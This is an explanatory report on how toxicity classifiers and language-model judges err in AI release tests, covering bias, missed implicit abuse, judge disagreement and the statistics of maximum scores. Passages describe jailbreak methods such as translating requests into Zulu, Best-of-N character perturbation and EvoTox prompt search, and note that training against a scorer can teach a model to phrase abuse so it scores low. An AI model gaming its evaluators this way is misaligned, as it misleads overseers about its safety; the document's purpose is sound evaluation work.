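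Because the last step, rescaling, uses the half-toxic dataset mentioned earlier, a score reflects the classifier's confidence on the assumption that half of all texts are toxic, whatever the real share is. Hartmann and colleagues add that the score doesn't measure severity. If a crude joke scores 0.95 and a death threat 0.80, the classifier is only more confident that the joke is toxic. The output with the highest score in a test is therefore not necessarily the most harmful one.

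### Harmless text that scores high

Toxicity classifiers often flag harmless text that shares words with abuse. The first sentence in this table comes from Jigsaw's early tests, and the others are invented.

| Kind of text | Harmless example |
|---|---|
| Identity term | "I am a gay man." |
| Dialect | "He be working late every night." |
| Reclaimed word | "Proud to be queer and marching on Saturday." |
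| Counterspeech | "Calling immigrants vermin is disgusting." |
| Quotation | "The witness heard him shout 'I'll kill you'." |
| Refusal that repeats the prompt | "I won't write a joke about women being stupid." |

Jigsaw reported the problem with identity terms in 2018 and later ran a public competition to reduce it, but it persisted. For *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent about five million queries to five commercial moderation services, including Perspective API and OpenAI's. (David Hartmann also led the 2026 review.) The services often relied on group names such as "black" to predict hate speech. They too often flagged harmless content about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people, reclaimed slurs, and replies that objected to hate. OpenAI's and Amazon's services did slightly better than the others.

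Scorers also over-flag African-American English, according to several studies cited in the 2026 review. In *Who Speaks Matters* (2024), four language models acting as judges changed some of their verdicts on whether a text was hate speech when signs of the speaker's ethnicity were added, either openly or through dialect. How often this happened depended on the ethnicity and the model's size. Such errors could lead a developer to hold back a chatbot because it answers in the user's dialect.

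Most toxicity classifiers respond more to words than to the writer's purpose, so they can misjudge quotations. The documentation of Detoxify, an open-source classifier, warns that it scores profanity as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author". A plot summary that quotes a film's swearing can therefore score like an insult.

Refusals are a particular problem in a test with adversarial prompts, because a well-behaved model will refuse most of them. In *SARSteer* (2025), a study of language models that accept speech, people checked an automated judge's verdicts on 500 responses. The judge had called 43 safe responses unsafe and missed three unsafe ones. In all 43, the model clearly refused, then explained why the request was dangerous or suggested something legitimate. Such a judge would wrongly flag more refusals from a model that explains them well.

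A response that repeats a harmful prompt can mislead a scorer even when it isn't a refusal. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested an attack that translates a harmful request into a language such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic and translates the answer back. Of 50 responses they reviewed from the model Vicuna, 31 only translated the request into English. The attack's measured success rate across three models was 96.0% when every response without a refusal phrase counted as harmful, but 2.7% when a language model with detailed scoring instructions judged the responses.

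Repetition can also be harmful, as it was when users got Tay to repeat abuse. A scorer that receives only the output can't distinguish that kind of attack from a translation exercise, so it also needs the prompt and some information about who will see the output.

The word "you" is a less obvious trigger. Yue and Vance asked Claude Haiku 5.5, a language model from Anthropic, to rate the news comments with the same question the crowd had answered. Among comments that the crowd considered non-toxic, Haiku flagged 12% of those without a "you" and 51% of those with four or more. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10%, respectively. Haiku called "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". All seven language models in the study over-flagged "you" to some extent.

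Yue and Vance did not find that Haiku over-flagged the word "you" in conversations between people and chatbots. Such a bias could have ruined a toxicity test with Haiku as the judge, since chatbots constantly address their users as "you". The risk is greater when testing a model that writes replies on a forum or social network, because Haiku did over-flag "you" in posts from Reddit, Gab and Wikipedia's discussion pages.

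### Harmful text that scores low

Scorers' reliance on words also leads them to miss abuse that avoids the usual vocabulary. *Lost in Moderation* quotes a plainly racist sentence, which claims that people's worth depends on the amount of melanin in their skin but contains no slur, insult or name of a group. All five services in that audit missed too much implicit hate, especially against LGBTQIA+ people. *Towards Safer AI Moderation* (2025) likewise found that both open and proprietary moderation models were poor at detecting subtle hate and bias.

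Labellers can't flag a code word they don't recognise, and a classifier trained on their labels won't learn it. In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026), for example, two researchers labelled texts by hand and sometimes disagreed because one of them didn't know an obscure harmful term. New code words also appear after training, so a classifier that is never updated gradually gets worse at detecting coded language.

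A scorer can perform much worse on a task that is close to, but outside, its original purpose. The 2026 review cites a study of tweets by members of the US Congress in which Perspective API's F1 for detecting political incivility was no higher than 0.33 at any threshold. F1 combines the share of uncivil tweets that the scorer finds with the share of its flags that are correct, and a perfect scorer gets 1.

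Language models used as judges also miss subtle harm. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) compared an automated judge with two safety experts on 270 responses. The judge and the experts disagreed on 36. In 26 of these the judge had missed a subtle harm, and in the other 10 it had flagged a harmless response. The paper reports that 94.4% of the judge's "unsafe" verdicts were correct, which implies that about 195 of the responses were harmful. The judge therefore missed about 13% of the harmful responses and wrongly flagged about 13% of the harmless ones. The paper gives lower rates, one violation in ten missed and 3.7% wrongly flagged, because it divides both counts by all 270 responses.

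Scorers tend to be less accurate in languages with less training data. In one study cited by the 2026 review, Perspective API gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. With a threshold between these scores, a model would fail a maximum toxicity test for using the English word but not the Hindi one. Scores can also be too high. Perspective API, for example, rates German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages. Jain and colleagues used the same service to compare 17 languages, so some of the differences they found between languages may come from the scorer.

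Classifiers can also miss abuse in long outputs. Perspective API scores only the first 501 characters of a text, or around 85 English words, and its documentation doesn't mention this limit. Gehman and colleagues' outputs of at most 20 tokens fit easily, but chatbot answers often don't. In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026), outputs from Dolly, an older open model and one of nine studied, averaged 182 words. The service would ignore about half of an output that long. An answer that starts politely and becomes abusive after the first 501 characters would be scored only on the polite part. Testers can avoid this by splitting long outputs into overlapping pieces and scoring each one, but every extra score is another chance for a false positive.

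### What a decade of relying on Perspective API did to research

Hartmann and colleagues' 2026 review covers 241 papers that use or study Perspective API. Eighteen criticise the tool. Of the remaining 223, 83 use it as a baseline for other classifiers, 50 use it to study online discussions, 29 to filter training data for language models, and 61 to evaluate language models. In the last three groups, any error in its scores carries into the results.

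The review's main criticism is that it is unclear exactly what the tool measures. Jigsaw describes attributes such as insult, threat and identity attack in one sentence each and doesn't explain how they relate to toxicity or whether the list is complete. Researchers have therefore used the toxicity score to make claims about hate speech, political incivility and the safety of language models, often without noting that these are different. Jigsaw also retrained the classifier without publishing version numbers or a full list of changes.

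When the same tool filters a model's training data and then grades the model, the test can miss problems caused by the tool's errors. Suppose a developer scores a large collection of web text with Perspective API and deletes everything above a threshold. The filter deletes harmless text in African-American English at a higher rate than other harmless text, and it leaves in politely worded hate, which the model then learns from. If the model produces similar hate, Perspective API gives that a low score too, so the test doesn't detect it. The test also doesn't measure whether the model has become worse at understanding people whose writing the filter removed.

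Google and DeepMind have both reported filtering training data with Perspective API. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence for this self-reinforcing loop is qualitative and that they haven't measured the size of its effect. The possibility of such a loop is still a good reason to run a release test with a scorer that wasn't used to select the training data.

Retraining a toxicity classifier can change the scores it gives to the same text. In February 2023, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the prompts that Gehman and colleagues had published in 2020, and the number of toxic prompts fell from 21,744 to 11,676. Their paper reports this as a 49% reduction, although its counts give 46%. The change was largest at the top of the scale, which determines the maximum. Gehman and colleagues had selected 25,000 full sentences with scores of 0.75 or more, and only 5,228 still scored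 that high in 2023.

Pozzobon and colleagues also rescored the outputs of the 37 models then in the HELM benchmark, which was only about six months old. The toxic fraction changed for 13 models, which altered the ranks of 24. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th to 23rd when its toxic fraction fell from 0.107 to 0.090. Most of the changes were small, and the least toxic models kept roughly the same ranks. But for UDDIA, a method for making GPT-2 less toxic, expected maximum toxicity fell from 0.332 to 0.236 within months of publication. A developer with a limit of 0.30 would have rejected the model on the first scoring and released it on the second, even though its outputs were the same.

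Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that testers keep a fixed set of texts and rescore it whenever they test a new model. If those scores change, the classifier has changed, and testers need to rescore earlier outputs before comparing them with new ones. They should also save every output and the date they scored it.

Developers will not be able to rescore text with Perspective API after the service closes on December 31, 2026. Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access in February and is not offering direct help with migration. To preserve a basis for comparison, Hartmann and colleagues have published the service's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. A developer whose release criterion depends on Perspective API can also score a set of its own models' outputs with both Perspective API and its replacement before the service closes.

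### How accurate the replacements are

The obvious alternatives to Perspective API are Detoxify, OpenAI's moderation endpoint, the downloadable classifiers Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, and general-purpose language models acting as judges. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that none of them combines a fixed, citable version with a clear definition of what it measures. They also caution that Perspective API's faults are unusually well documented, so having fewer known faults doesn't make another tool better.

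Yue and Vance's comparison includes several of the candidates. The crowd considered 7.6% of the comments toxic. In the rows marked "matched", the scorer flags about the same share, choosing the comments it scored highest. In the other model rows, the flags come from the scorer's own verdict or a usual threshold.

| Scorer | Toxic comments flagged | Non-toxic comments flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One human rater | 59.5% | 6.5% |
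| Detoxify, threshold 0.6 | 34.8% | 1.2% |
| Detoxify, matched | 54.2% | 3.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, own verdict | 65.1% | 18.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, matched | 36.6% | 5.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, own verdict | 74.5% | 23.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, matched | 38.2% | 5.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, matched | 35.6% | 5.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, own verdict | 92.2% | 54.1% |

When Detoxify and the much newer Claude models flagged the same number of comments, Detoxify found more of the toxic ones and wrongly flagged fewer others. All the results for Sonnet and Llama, and the matched result for Haiku, come from a 5% sample. This doesn't prove that Detoxify is better at judging toxicity in general, because it was trained on data from Jigsaw's public competitions and so learned a definition close to the one the crowd used. People wrote all of these comments, and a scorer may make different errors on text from a language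 model.

The judges' own verdicts differ mainly in strictness. Qwen2.5-7B flagged more than half of the comments that the crowd considered non-toxic, so it would be useless for a release test unless the testers set a higher threshold for flagging. Haiku's verdicts were fairly stable. When Yue and Vance had it relabel the same 60,668 comments in a later batch, only 2.4% of its flags changed.

OpenAI's endpoint is free and sorts harmful text into thirteen fixed categories. Developers usually call it by a name that always refers to the latest version, so OpenAI can change the model without their noticing, as Jigsaw did with Perspective API. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* reports the endpoint's consistency with human labels as 0.81. If that is the share of matching verdicts, it is about the same as Perspective API's 80% on GPT-2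 outputs.

Becker and colleagues' study is more relevant to release tests because all its texts come from language models. It repeats *HateBench* (2025), which found that detectors had more difficulty classifying hate speech from newer models. The replication broadly confirmed the original results but found them slightly overstated. OpenAI's current endpoint was also slightly more robust than its predecessor against text that attackers had altered to avoid detection. But the three most recent OpenAI models in the study produced no hate speech, even with prompts designed to get around their safety training. It therefore remains unclear how well detectors would recognise hate speech from the newest models, which is the kind a release test needs to find.

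Becker and colleagues could not label all 16,524 outputs by hand, so they used GPT-5-mini as a judge and compared its labels with the human labels from the original study. It matched 86.4% of them. Most of its errors were false positives. It called about 18% of the non-hateful texts hateful and missed about 8% of the hateful ones. Its F1 was 0.96 for texts about Christians but only 0.76 for texts about Black people and 0.75 for texts about Asian people. On 900 new outputs, it matched 87.6% of the labels overall but only 64% for OPT, an older model from Meta that often produces incoherent text. A judge's overall accuracy can therefore be a misleading guide to its accuracy on a particular model's outputs or on abuse of a particular group.

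Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma classify text according to a written policy. Developers can download a copy that will not change or disappear, and they can adapt the policy to their product, for example by allowing swearing but not slurs. Hartmann and colleagues object that this leaves the definition of harm to whoever writes the policy. Two developers using the same version of Llama Guard may have scored text under different policies, so each needs to publish its policy with its scores.

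*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala et al., 2026) compared Llama Guard 4 with six general-purpose language models on 56 prompts about violence, crime and similar subjects. Llama Guard rated 29% of the prompts safe, while the six models rated at most 7% safe. These figures overstate the difference, because the six models could also answer "dual use" and did so for 6% to 35% of the prompts. The comparison did not include ShieldGemma, and it covered only prompts, so it is weak evidence about how Llama Guard would rate a model's outputs.

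### How far judges disagree about the same outputs

If two judges give different verdicts on the same output, at least one of them is wrong or they are applying different definitions. A simple percentage of agreement can conceal such disagreement. If two judges each flag 5% of outputs at random, they will agree on 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, of the outputs, because both will call most of them safe. Researchers therefore also report measures that correct for the agreement expected by chance, such as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

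Vishnubhotla and colleagues had their six models judge the safety of responses from GPT-4o-mini. For the English prompts about violence and crime, average agreement was 92% and alpha was 0.60. For advice in regulated fields such as finance, agreement was 74% and alpha was -0.04, so the judges agreed no more than by chance. Agreement on violence was lower in some other languages, with an alpha of 0.48 in Hindi and 0.42 in Telugu. Agreement on toxicity is probably closer to agreement on violence than on financial advice, since insults and threats are usually visible in the text. Agreement on polite or implicit abuse may be closer to that on financial advice, because judges have to infer the harm.

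The same judge can also give different verdicts on responses that mean the same thing. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues reworded responses about regulated advice without changing their meaning, Gemini 2.5 Flash's safety verdicts matched only 78% of the time, with an alpha of 0.34. A model could therefore pass or fail such a test because of the tone or sentence order of its responses.

*Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) reports much worse agreement. Three judges rated about 280,000 responses from fifteen benchmarks and were unanimous on only 22% of them. Each pair of judges agreed on between 36% and 53%. If the judges had only two labels to choose from, coin flips would have made them unanimous more often, 25% of the time, which suggests that they applied opposite standards to many of the responses. Two of the three judges were small models, and the benchmarks covered general knowledge as well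 as safety, so the result may not carry over to toxicity.

Agreement was far better among the judges in *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025), where five large models from different companies agreed on 89.1% of verdicts on average, or 0.76 after correcting for chance. Their majority vote matched the majority of three human annotators on 92.2% of 500 responses. Most of the remaining disagreements over whether a response was harmful concerned borderline severity or cultural context, and the paper attributes only 13% of them to clear mistakes by the judges. A majority vote among large models can be quite accurate when the question is clear, but it doesn't correct a bias that the judges share, such as the one all seven language models showed with "you".

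Judges can also err in opposite directions. In *UDHRBench* (2026), which tests language models on human rights, Grok, Gemini and Fanar missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged acceptable responses. Fanar's ratio of missed violations to false flags was about fourteen to one with one set of instructions, twenty to one with another, and about five to one when the instructions included worked examples. Another judge made more false flags than misses. A developer who switches judges could therefore see a model's failure rate rise or fall sharply even though the model hasn't changed.

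Sometimes a judge gives no verdict. One judge in *UDHRBench* had a safety filter that blocked it from rating many responses, disproportionately the bad ones. *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs* (2025) describes a small Llama model that was asked whether a text condoning rape was toxic and answered that it could not generate toxic text. If the testing software records a missing verdict as 0 or drops the output, the most abusive outputs are the most likely to be missed. Testers should count each missing verdict as a failure until a person has read the output.

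## What scorer errors do to a maximum

If a scorer wrongly flags one acceptable output in 200, the average toxicity over a large test hardly changes, but the maximum will almost certainly be wrong. A scorer that misses the worst outputs can also make the maximum too low.

### How a maximum selects errors

Suppose output $i$ has a true score $t_i$, which a careful panel of people would give it, and the scorer adds an error $e_i$. The two summaries treat the errors differently:

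$$\text{average}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}t_i+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}e_i\qquad\qquad\text{maximum}=\max_i\,(t_i+e_i)$$

When scores are averaged over $n$ outputs, overestimates and underestimates partly cancel. If the errors are independent, with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, the error in the average is typically about $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. The maximum is the largest sum of true score and error on any single output, so an underestimate on one output can't offset an overestimate on another.

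In an invented example, every output has a true score of 0.30, and the scorer's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.07. Over 1,000 outputs, the average score will typically be within about 0.002 of the true value. The highest score will be around 0.48 in a test of 100 outputs and 0.53 in a test of 1,000. The larger test therefore fails the model at a threshold of 0.5, although none of its outputs is toxic. A reader who looked at the highest-scoring output would find it no worse than the rest.

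Averages are also wrong when the errors are all in the same direction. If a scorer rates German text 0.10 too high, the average for German will be 0.10 too high however large the test is.

Researchers still report the highest score. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026), a paper on making language models less toxic, gives both the highest Perspective API score in the test and the mean of the 50 highest. One scoring error can determine the maximum, but it can raise the mean by at most 0.02.

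### The chance of at least one false alarm

For a release decision, the errors that matter most are those that push an acceptable output over the threshold. Let $a$ be the probability that this happens to any one acceptable output. The scorer rates all $n$ acceptable outputs correctly with probability $(1-a)^n$ if its errors are independent, so

$$P(\text{at least one false alarm})=1-(1-a)^n$$

With a false-positive rate of 0.5%, the probability of at least one false alarm among 1,000 acceptable outputs is 99.3%. With a rate of 0.01%, the probability is still about 92% in a test with 25,000 acceptable outputs (1,000 prompts with 25 samples each).

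| False-positive rate per output | 1,000 acceptable outputs | 25,000 acceptable outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99.3% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 10% | 92% |
| 0.001% | 1% | 22% |

With 25,000 outputs, the risk of a false hold stays below 5% only if the scorer wrongly flags no more than about two acceptable outputs in a million. By the rule of three, confirming a rate that low would take about 1.5 million acceptable outputs with no false alarms, and people would have to check that all of them were acceptable. Developers are unlikely to do this, so a large test can't rely on the scorer alone.

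The same formula applies to the samples from one prompt. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge with a false-positive rate of 1% would count 39.5% of prompts as failures after 50 attempts each, even if no response were harmful. Their error rates are hypothetical, but they sensibly conclude that testers who have checked a scorer on single responses need to check it again on the highest-scoring response out of many.

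Real error rates can be far higher than 1%. The automated judge in *SARSteer* wrongly flagged 43 of the 314 responses that people considered safe, or 13.7%. At that rate, a test with five safe responses would have a 52% chance of at least one false alarm. The rate in an ordinary test could differ, because the researchers chose the responses to cover different groups.

Those 43 errors were not independent, since the scorer made every one on a refusal followed by harmless related content. When errors cluster like this, the result depends on how often the model writes such responses, and rerunning the test would repeat the errors. A model that always adds related content to its refusals would raise many false alarms, while one that never does might raise none.

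### When the scorer misses every harmful output

In one way, missed harms affect a maximum less than false alarms do, because the scorer has to catch only one harmful output to block the model's release. Suppose the scorer misses 20% of harmful outputs, and a test produces three. If the misses are independent, the probability that the scorer misses all three is 0.2³, or 0.8%.

If the misses share a cause, the probability of missing all three outputs can be as high as 20%. This would happen if all three used the same code word and the scorer had a 20% chance of not recognising it. Further samples wouldn't help, because the scorer would be just as likely to miss a hundred outputs with that code word as three. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing all hundred would be practically zero.

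In a release test, a scorer may miss several harmful outputs for the same reason. All the outputs come from one model, which may tend to be abusive in a particular way, and many come from the same prompt. A developer should therefore not assume that a scorer with a known miss rate will catch at least one of several harmful outputs.

### Searching for high scores

A program that searches for adversarial prompts repeatedly selects for scorer errors, because at each step it keeps the prompt whose response scores highest. A response can score higher because it is more abusive or because the scorer overestimates its toxicity by more, and the search keeps the prompt in either case. If one rewording leads to a mild insult that scores 0.4 and another to a harmless film quotation that scores 0.9, the search continues from the prompt that produced the quotation.

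*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) measured how much this matters for attacks on four open models. The researchers ran five attacks on 100 harmful requests, and people labelled 6,642 of the responses that an automated judge had flagged as harmful. One attack, Best-of-N, tries up to 10,000 versions of a request, each with small random changes to its characters, and keeps the response that a judge rates most harmful. In one comparison, Best-of-N appeared to be the most successful attack, but it was the least successful after the researchers corrected for false positives. Attacks that improved their prompts step by step did not consistently produce responses that human raters considered more harmful.

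The researchers also tried four other judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses. On average, these judges were right only slightly more than half the time. The first judge had already removed the easy cases, such as plain refusals, so this result does not show that judges are useless on ordinary outputs. But a maximum depends on the kind of output that was left, which a scorer has already rated as harmful.

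A search can also find real abuse. *How Toxic Can You Get?* (Corbo, Bancale and colleagues, 2025) describes a search method called EvoTox. It has a language model rephrase a question in several ways, keeps the version that leads to the highest Perspective API scores, and repeats. Thirty psychologists and psychotherapists rated responses from 1 (not toxic) to 5 (extremely toxic). Responses to the original questions averaged 1.6, and responses to the final versions averaged 4.5. An average of 4.5 means at most one rating in eight was "not toxic", so false positives can't explain most of the increase. The sample had only 30 responses of each kind, and all the raters were Western European.

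The two studies probably differ because they looked for different harms. EvoTox steered its questions towards racism, homophobia, sexism and insults, which people and classifiers both tend to recognise when they are explicit. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, a judge had to decide whether a response complied with a harmful request, and a response can sound compliant without complying.

Testers can reduce the problem by using one scorer to guide the search and another for the final result, as Nguyen and colleagues recommend. Then an error that only the first scorer makes will not count against the model.

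### Training against a scorer

Training a model to get low scores creates the reverse problem. Suppose a model produces 100 harmful outputs in 10,000, and the scorer detects 80 of them. The scorer also wrongly flags 0.5% of the acceptable outputs, or about 50. Training then removes 90% of the harmful outputs that the scorer detects and none of the 20 that it misses.

| Per 10,000 outputs | Before training | After training |
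|---|---|---|
| Harmful and detected | 80 | 8 |
| Harmful and missed | 20 | 20 |
| Acceptable but flagged | 50 | 50 |
| Share of harmful outputs that the scorer misses | 20% | 71% |
| Share of flagged outputs that are harmful | 62% | 14% |

The training reduced the number of harmful outputs from 100 to 28, but most of the remaining harm is of the kind the scorer can't detect, and most of the flagged outputs are harmless. The maximum is therefore much less informative about the trained model than it was about the original. Real training could also reduce some of the undetected harm, or increase it if the model learns to express the same abuse in words that score low. *Unveiling the Implicit Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2023) found existing classifiers so poor at detecting implicit abuse written by language models that its results had to rely on human labels.

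The best-known evidence on high scores after detoxification comes from a DeepMind study. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, trained a language model with 1.4 billion parameters on web text and compared three ways of making it less toxic:

- They removed training documents with a Perspective API score above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05. The strictest limit left only 22% of the documents.
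- They filtered the model's outputs with a separate classifier. The model wrote up to four continuations, and the filter accepted the first that scored below 0.01, or else the lowest-scoring of the four.
- They used PPLM, the steering method that Gehman and colleagues had also tested.

On toxic prompts from Gehman and colleagues' dataset, with 25 samples each, the automatic scores fell sharply:

| Version of the model | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability |
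|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.72 | 87% |
| PPLM | 0.66 | 76% |
| Training data filtered at 0.05 | 0.47 | 41% |
| Output filter | 0.42 | 31% |
| Filtered training data and output filter | 0.28 | 8% |
| All three methods | 0.25 | 8% |

The researchers then asked 49 people to rate 300 continuations from each version they studied, with at least three raters for each text. They included more high-scoring texts than a random sample would contain and corrected for this in the averages. Average toxicity in the human ratings fell roughly in line with the automatic scores, which confirmed that the methods worked.

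Among continuations with a Perspective API score above 0.75, people judged far fewer to be toxic than the scores suggested, and the gap widened as detoxification became stronger. After the strongest measures, most of these texts were false positives. Welbl and colleagues show this in a chart but don't give an exact share. With all three methods combined, only three texts were left in the highest range.

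The paper's examples include a description of a Belgian-style ale that scored 0.90 and an advertisement for double bass lessons that scored 0.95. Five of the seven examples listed contain a word, such as "spiciness" or "spiccato", that begins with the letters of an ethnic slur. This may explain the scores, although the paper doesn't discuss it. A release test with a threshold of 0.5 could have blocked the model because of the ale description alone.

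Even the order of the highest scores became unreliable. For toxic prompts, the rank correlation between human ratings and scores above 0.75 was 0.65 for the original model and 0.13 for the model with the most strictly filtered training data. For non-toxic prompts, the correlations were −0.11 and −0.33 respectively, so texts with higher scores tended to be ones people considered less toxic. These figures come from small groups of texts, but they suggest that a detoxified model's highest score is a poor guide to its worst output.

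The detoxification also made the model worse at predicting text about and by minority groups. Welbl and colleagues measured this by loss, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. Filtering the training data increased the loss more for text about actresses than about actors, more for text about African, Asian and Hispanic Americans than about European Americans, and more for tweets in African-American English than in white-aligned English. Overall, the model trained on the most strictly filtered data predicted text about as well as a model a third of its size trained on unfiltered data, though raters noticed little difference in grammar or clarity.

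The word "gay" illustrates how the scorer contributed to this. Among outputs that scored above 0.5, it appeared in 4.1% of those from the original model and 30.2% of those produced after the strictest data filtering. One of the researchers read 50 continuations and judged 32% to be false positives, 34% unclear and 34% toxic.

The scorer also exaggerated differences between dialects. After the strictest filtering, the toxicity probability was 22% for prompts in African-American English and 14% for prompts in white-aligned English. Human raters read 100 continuations for each dialect and found similar levels of toxicity in both.

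*A Coin Flip for Safety* is the closest recent counterpart to this rating study. It also found many false positives among high-scoring outputs, using newer models and judges. But it measured harmful help instead of toxicity and did not compare a model before and after detoxification, so it does not show how often a current toxicity scorer would produce such false positives on a current chatbot's outputs.

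### Human review of the highest-scoring outputs

The most direct remedy is to have people read every output above the threshold and to base the release decision on their verdicts. In a test of 25,000 acceptable outputs with a false-positive rate of 0.5%, they would have about 125 to read, which is manageable. This review can prevent false holds, but it can't find harmful outputs that scored below the threshold.

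Reviewers' mistakes accumulate in the same way as a scorer's. A reviewer who wrongly flagged 6.5% of acceptable texts, like the single raters in Yue and Vance's data, would almost certainly confirm at least one of the 125 false alarms. With a majority vote of three independent reviewers, the chance would still be about 78%. If all three had to agree, it would drop to about 3%, but they would confirm only about 21% of the toxic outputs, because single raters recognised only 59.5% of toxic texts. These rates could be worse for texts that a scorer has already misclassified.

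Reviewers therefore need detailed instructions. Welbl and colleagues' raters were unsure how to treat quotations of toxic text, sarcasm, neutral reports about crime and rudeness towards hateful groups. The work is also unpleasant. About 62% of the raters said it affected their well-being more than similar tasks without toxic text.

### A second scorer

Testers can also count an output as toxic only if two scorers flag it. If each wrongly flags 0.5% of acceptable outputs and their errors are independent, both flag the same one with a probability of 0.0025%. The chance of a false alarm in 1,000 outputs then drops from 99.3% to 2.5%. If the errors have a correlation of $\varphi$, the joint rate is

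$$a^2+\varphi\,a(1-a)$$

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), a study of language models that judge pairs of responses, found an average error correlation of 0.24 between different models. With that correlation, both scorers would wrongly flag the same output 0.12% of the time. The chance of at least one such false alarm in 1,000 outputs would be 70%, so the second scorer would help much less than its error rate suggests.

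Requiring two flags also increases missed harms. If each scorer independently misses 20% of harmful outputs, both flag only 64% of them. Testers who worry more about missed harms can count an output as toxic if either scorer flags it. If errors are independent, this reduces the misses to 4% but roughly doubles the false alarms. If errors have a correlation of 0.24, the misses fall to about 8%.

Adding judges has limited value. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine language models were worth about 2.2 independent judges, by the same formula that applies to samples from one prompt. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, but if their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would have been expected in the whole test. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, ten judges were worth about 2.9 independent ones on safety data. The first study was not about toxicity, and the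 second was about choices between two responses, so the numbers could differ for a toxicity test.

A scorer of a different type may not make independent errors either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised decision models at grading against written criteria, and the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, three of the judges were right on 51% to 59% of outputs overall, but on only 17% to 30% of those that all the other judges got wrong. The human raters may have mislabelled some of these outputs, which would make every judge appear wrong at once. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) explains that averaging several evaluators can suppress errors specific to one of them but not errors they all share.

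Testers should at least avoid a judge from the company that made the model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges tend to overrate models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same provider, because they accept wrong answers they would also have given. The study measured accuracy, but a judge could overlook a related model's abusive output for a similar reason.

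### Random checks of low-scoring outputs

People have to read outputs that the scorer rated acceptable to find the harms it missed. *A Coin Flip for Safety* did not do this, because labelling mostly harmless responses would have used up its budget. Its results therefore give little information about how much harm the first judge missed. Nguyen and colleagues recommend reviewing both the outputs that receive conflicting scores and a representative sample of the full set.

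A random check can easily miss rare failures. If people read 300 randomly chosen low-scoring outputs and find nothing harmful, then by the rule of three, up to 1% of such outputs could still be harmful. In a test of 25,000, that could be 250 missed harms, any one of which should have held the model back. Testers are more likely to find these harms if they take extra samples from the most provocative prompts and from scores just below the threshold, but then they have to weight the results to estimate an overall rate.

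*Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses human ratings more systematically. People rate every response to a sample of prompts. For each possible cut-off on the machine's score, the method takes each prompt's worst human rating among the responses that score below the cut-off, and calculates the CVaR of these ratings across prompts. It then chooses the highest cut-off where an upper confidence bound on the CVaR is within a set limit both there and at every lower cut-off.

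With enough prompts, the guarantee holds however poorly the machine's scores match human judgment. But a poor match leads to a low cut-off, which rejects many acceptable responses. The method also requires later prompts to come from the same population as the sample, and hostile users' prompts won't. Like any limit on CVaR, the guarantee can't rule out a single severe output.

### Review rules fixed before the test

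Human review lets a developer explain away every bad result. A team that knows the release depends on a flagged output may dismiss a threat as a joke. The release criterion therefore has to specify in advance which outputs people will read, how many reviewers each output gets, how they settle disagreements and how they treat quotations and sarcasm. Reviewers should not know which model produced the text, and the developer should record every flag the reviewers overrule.

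Fixed rules can be wrong, and they can't cover every case. If people discover during the test that the scorer flags every mention of double basses, forbidding any change to the rules would cause a false hold, but allowing changes for good reasons would reopen the loophole. One compromise is to let reviewers outside the developer's team overrule the scorer on single outputs, but postpone any rule changes until the next test. If those reviewers can't agree on an output, it should count as toxic.

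## Choosing the threshold

A developer who raises the threshold gets fewer false alarms but misses more harmful outputs, and lowering it does the reverse. Only a better scorer can reduce both errors at once. The right threshold depends mainly on how serious each error is and how common harmful outputs are. A threshold chosen for a live filter is rarely right for a release test.

### Filters and release tests

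A filter that wrongly blocks an acceptable answer affects one user, who can usually rephrase the request, while a release test that wrongly holds back a model denies all of its answers to everyone. Missing a harmful output matters more in a filter, because that output reaches a user, whereas a release test needs to catch only one of a model's harmful outputs to hold the model back.

In an invented example, a model produces 10,000 outputs, 100 of them harmful, and a filter could use any of three thresholds:

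| Threshold | Missed harms | False blocks | All blocked outputs | Share of blocked outputs that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 495 | 585 | 15% |
| 0.7 | 25 | 198 | 273 | 27% |
| 0.9 | 60 | 20 | 60 | 67% |

Each of the three thresholds could be reasonable for a filter, but none is reasonable for a release criterion based on the maximum score. The model correctly fails at all three, but a model that produced only the 9,900 acceptable outputs would fail too, because 20 of those outputs score above 0.9.

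### What each error costs

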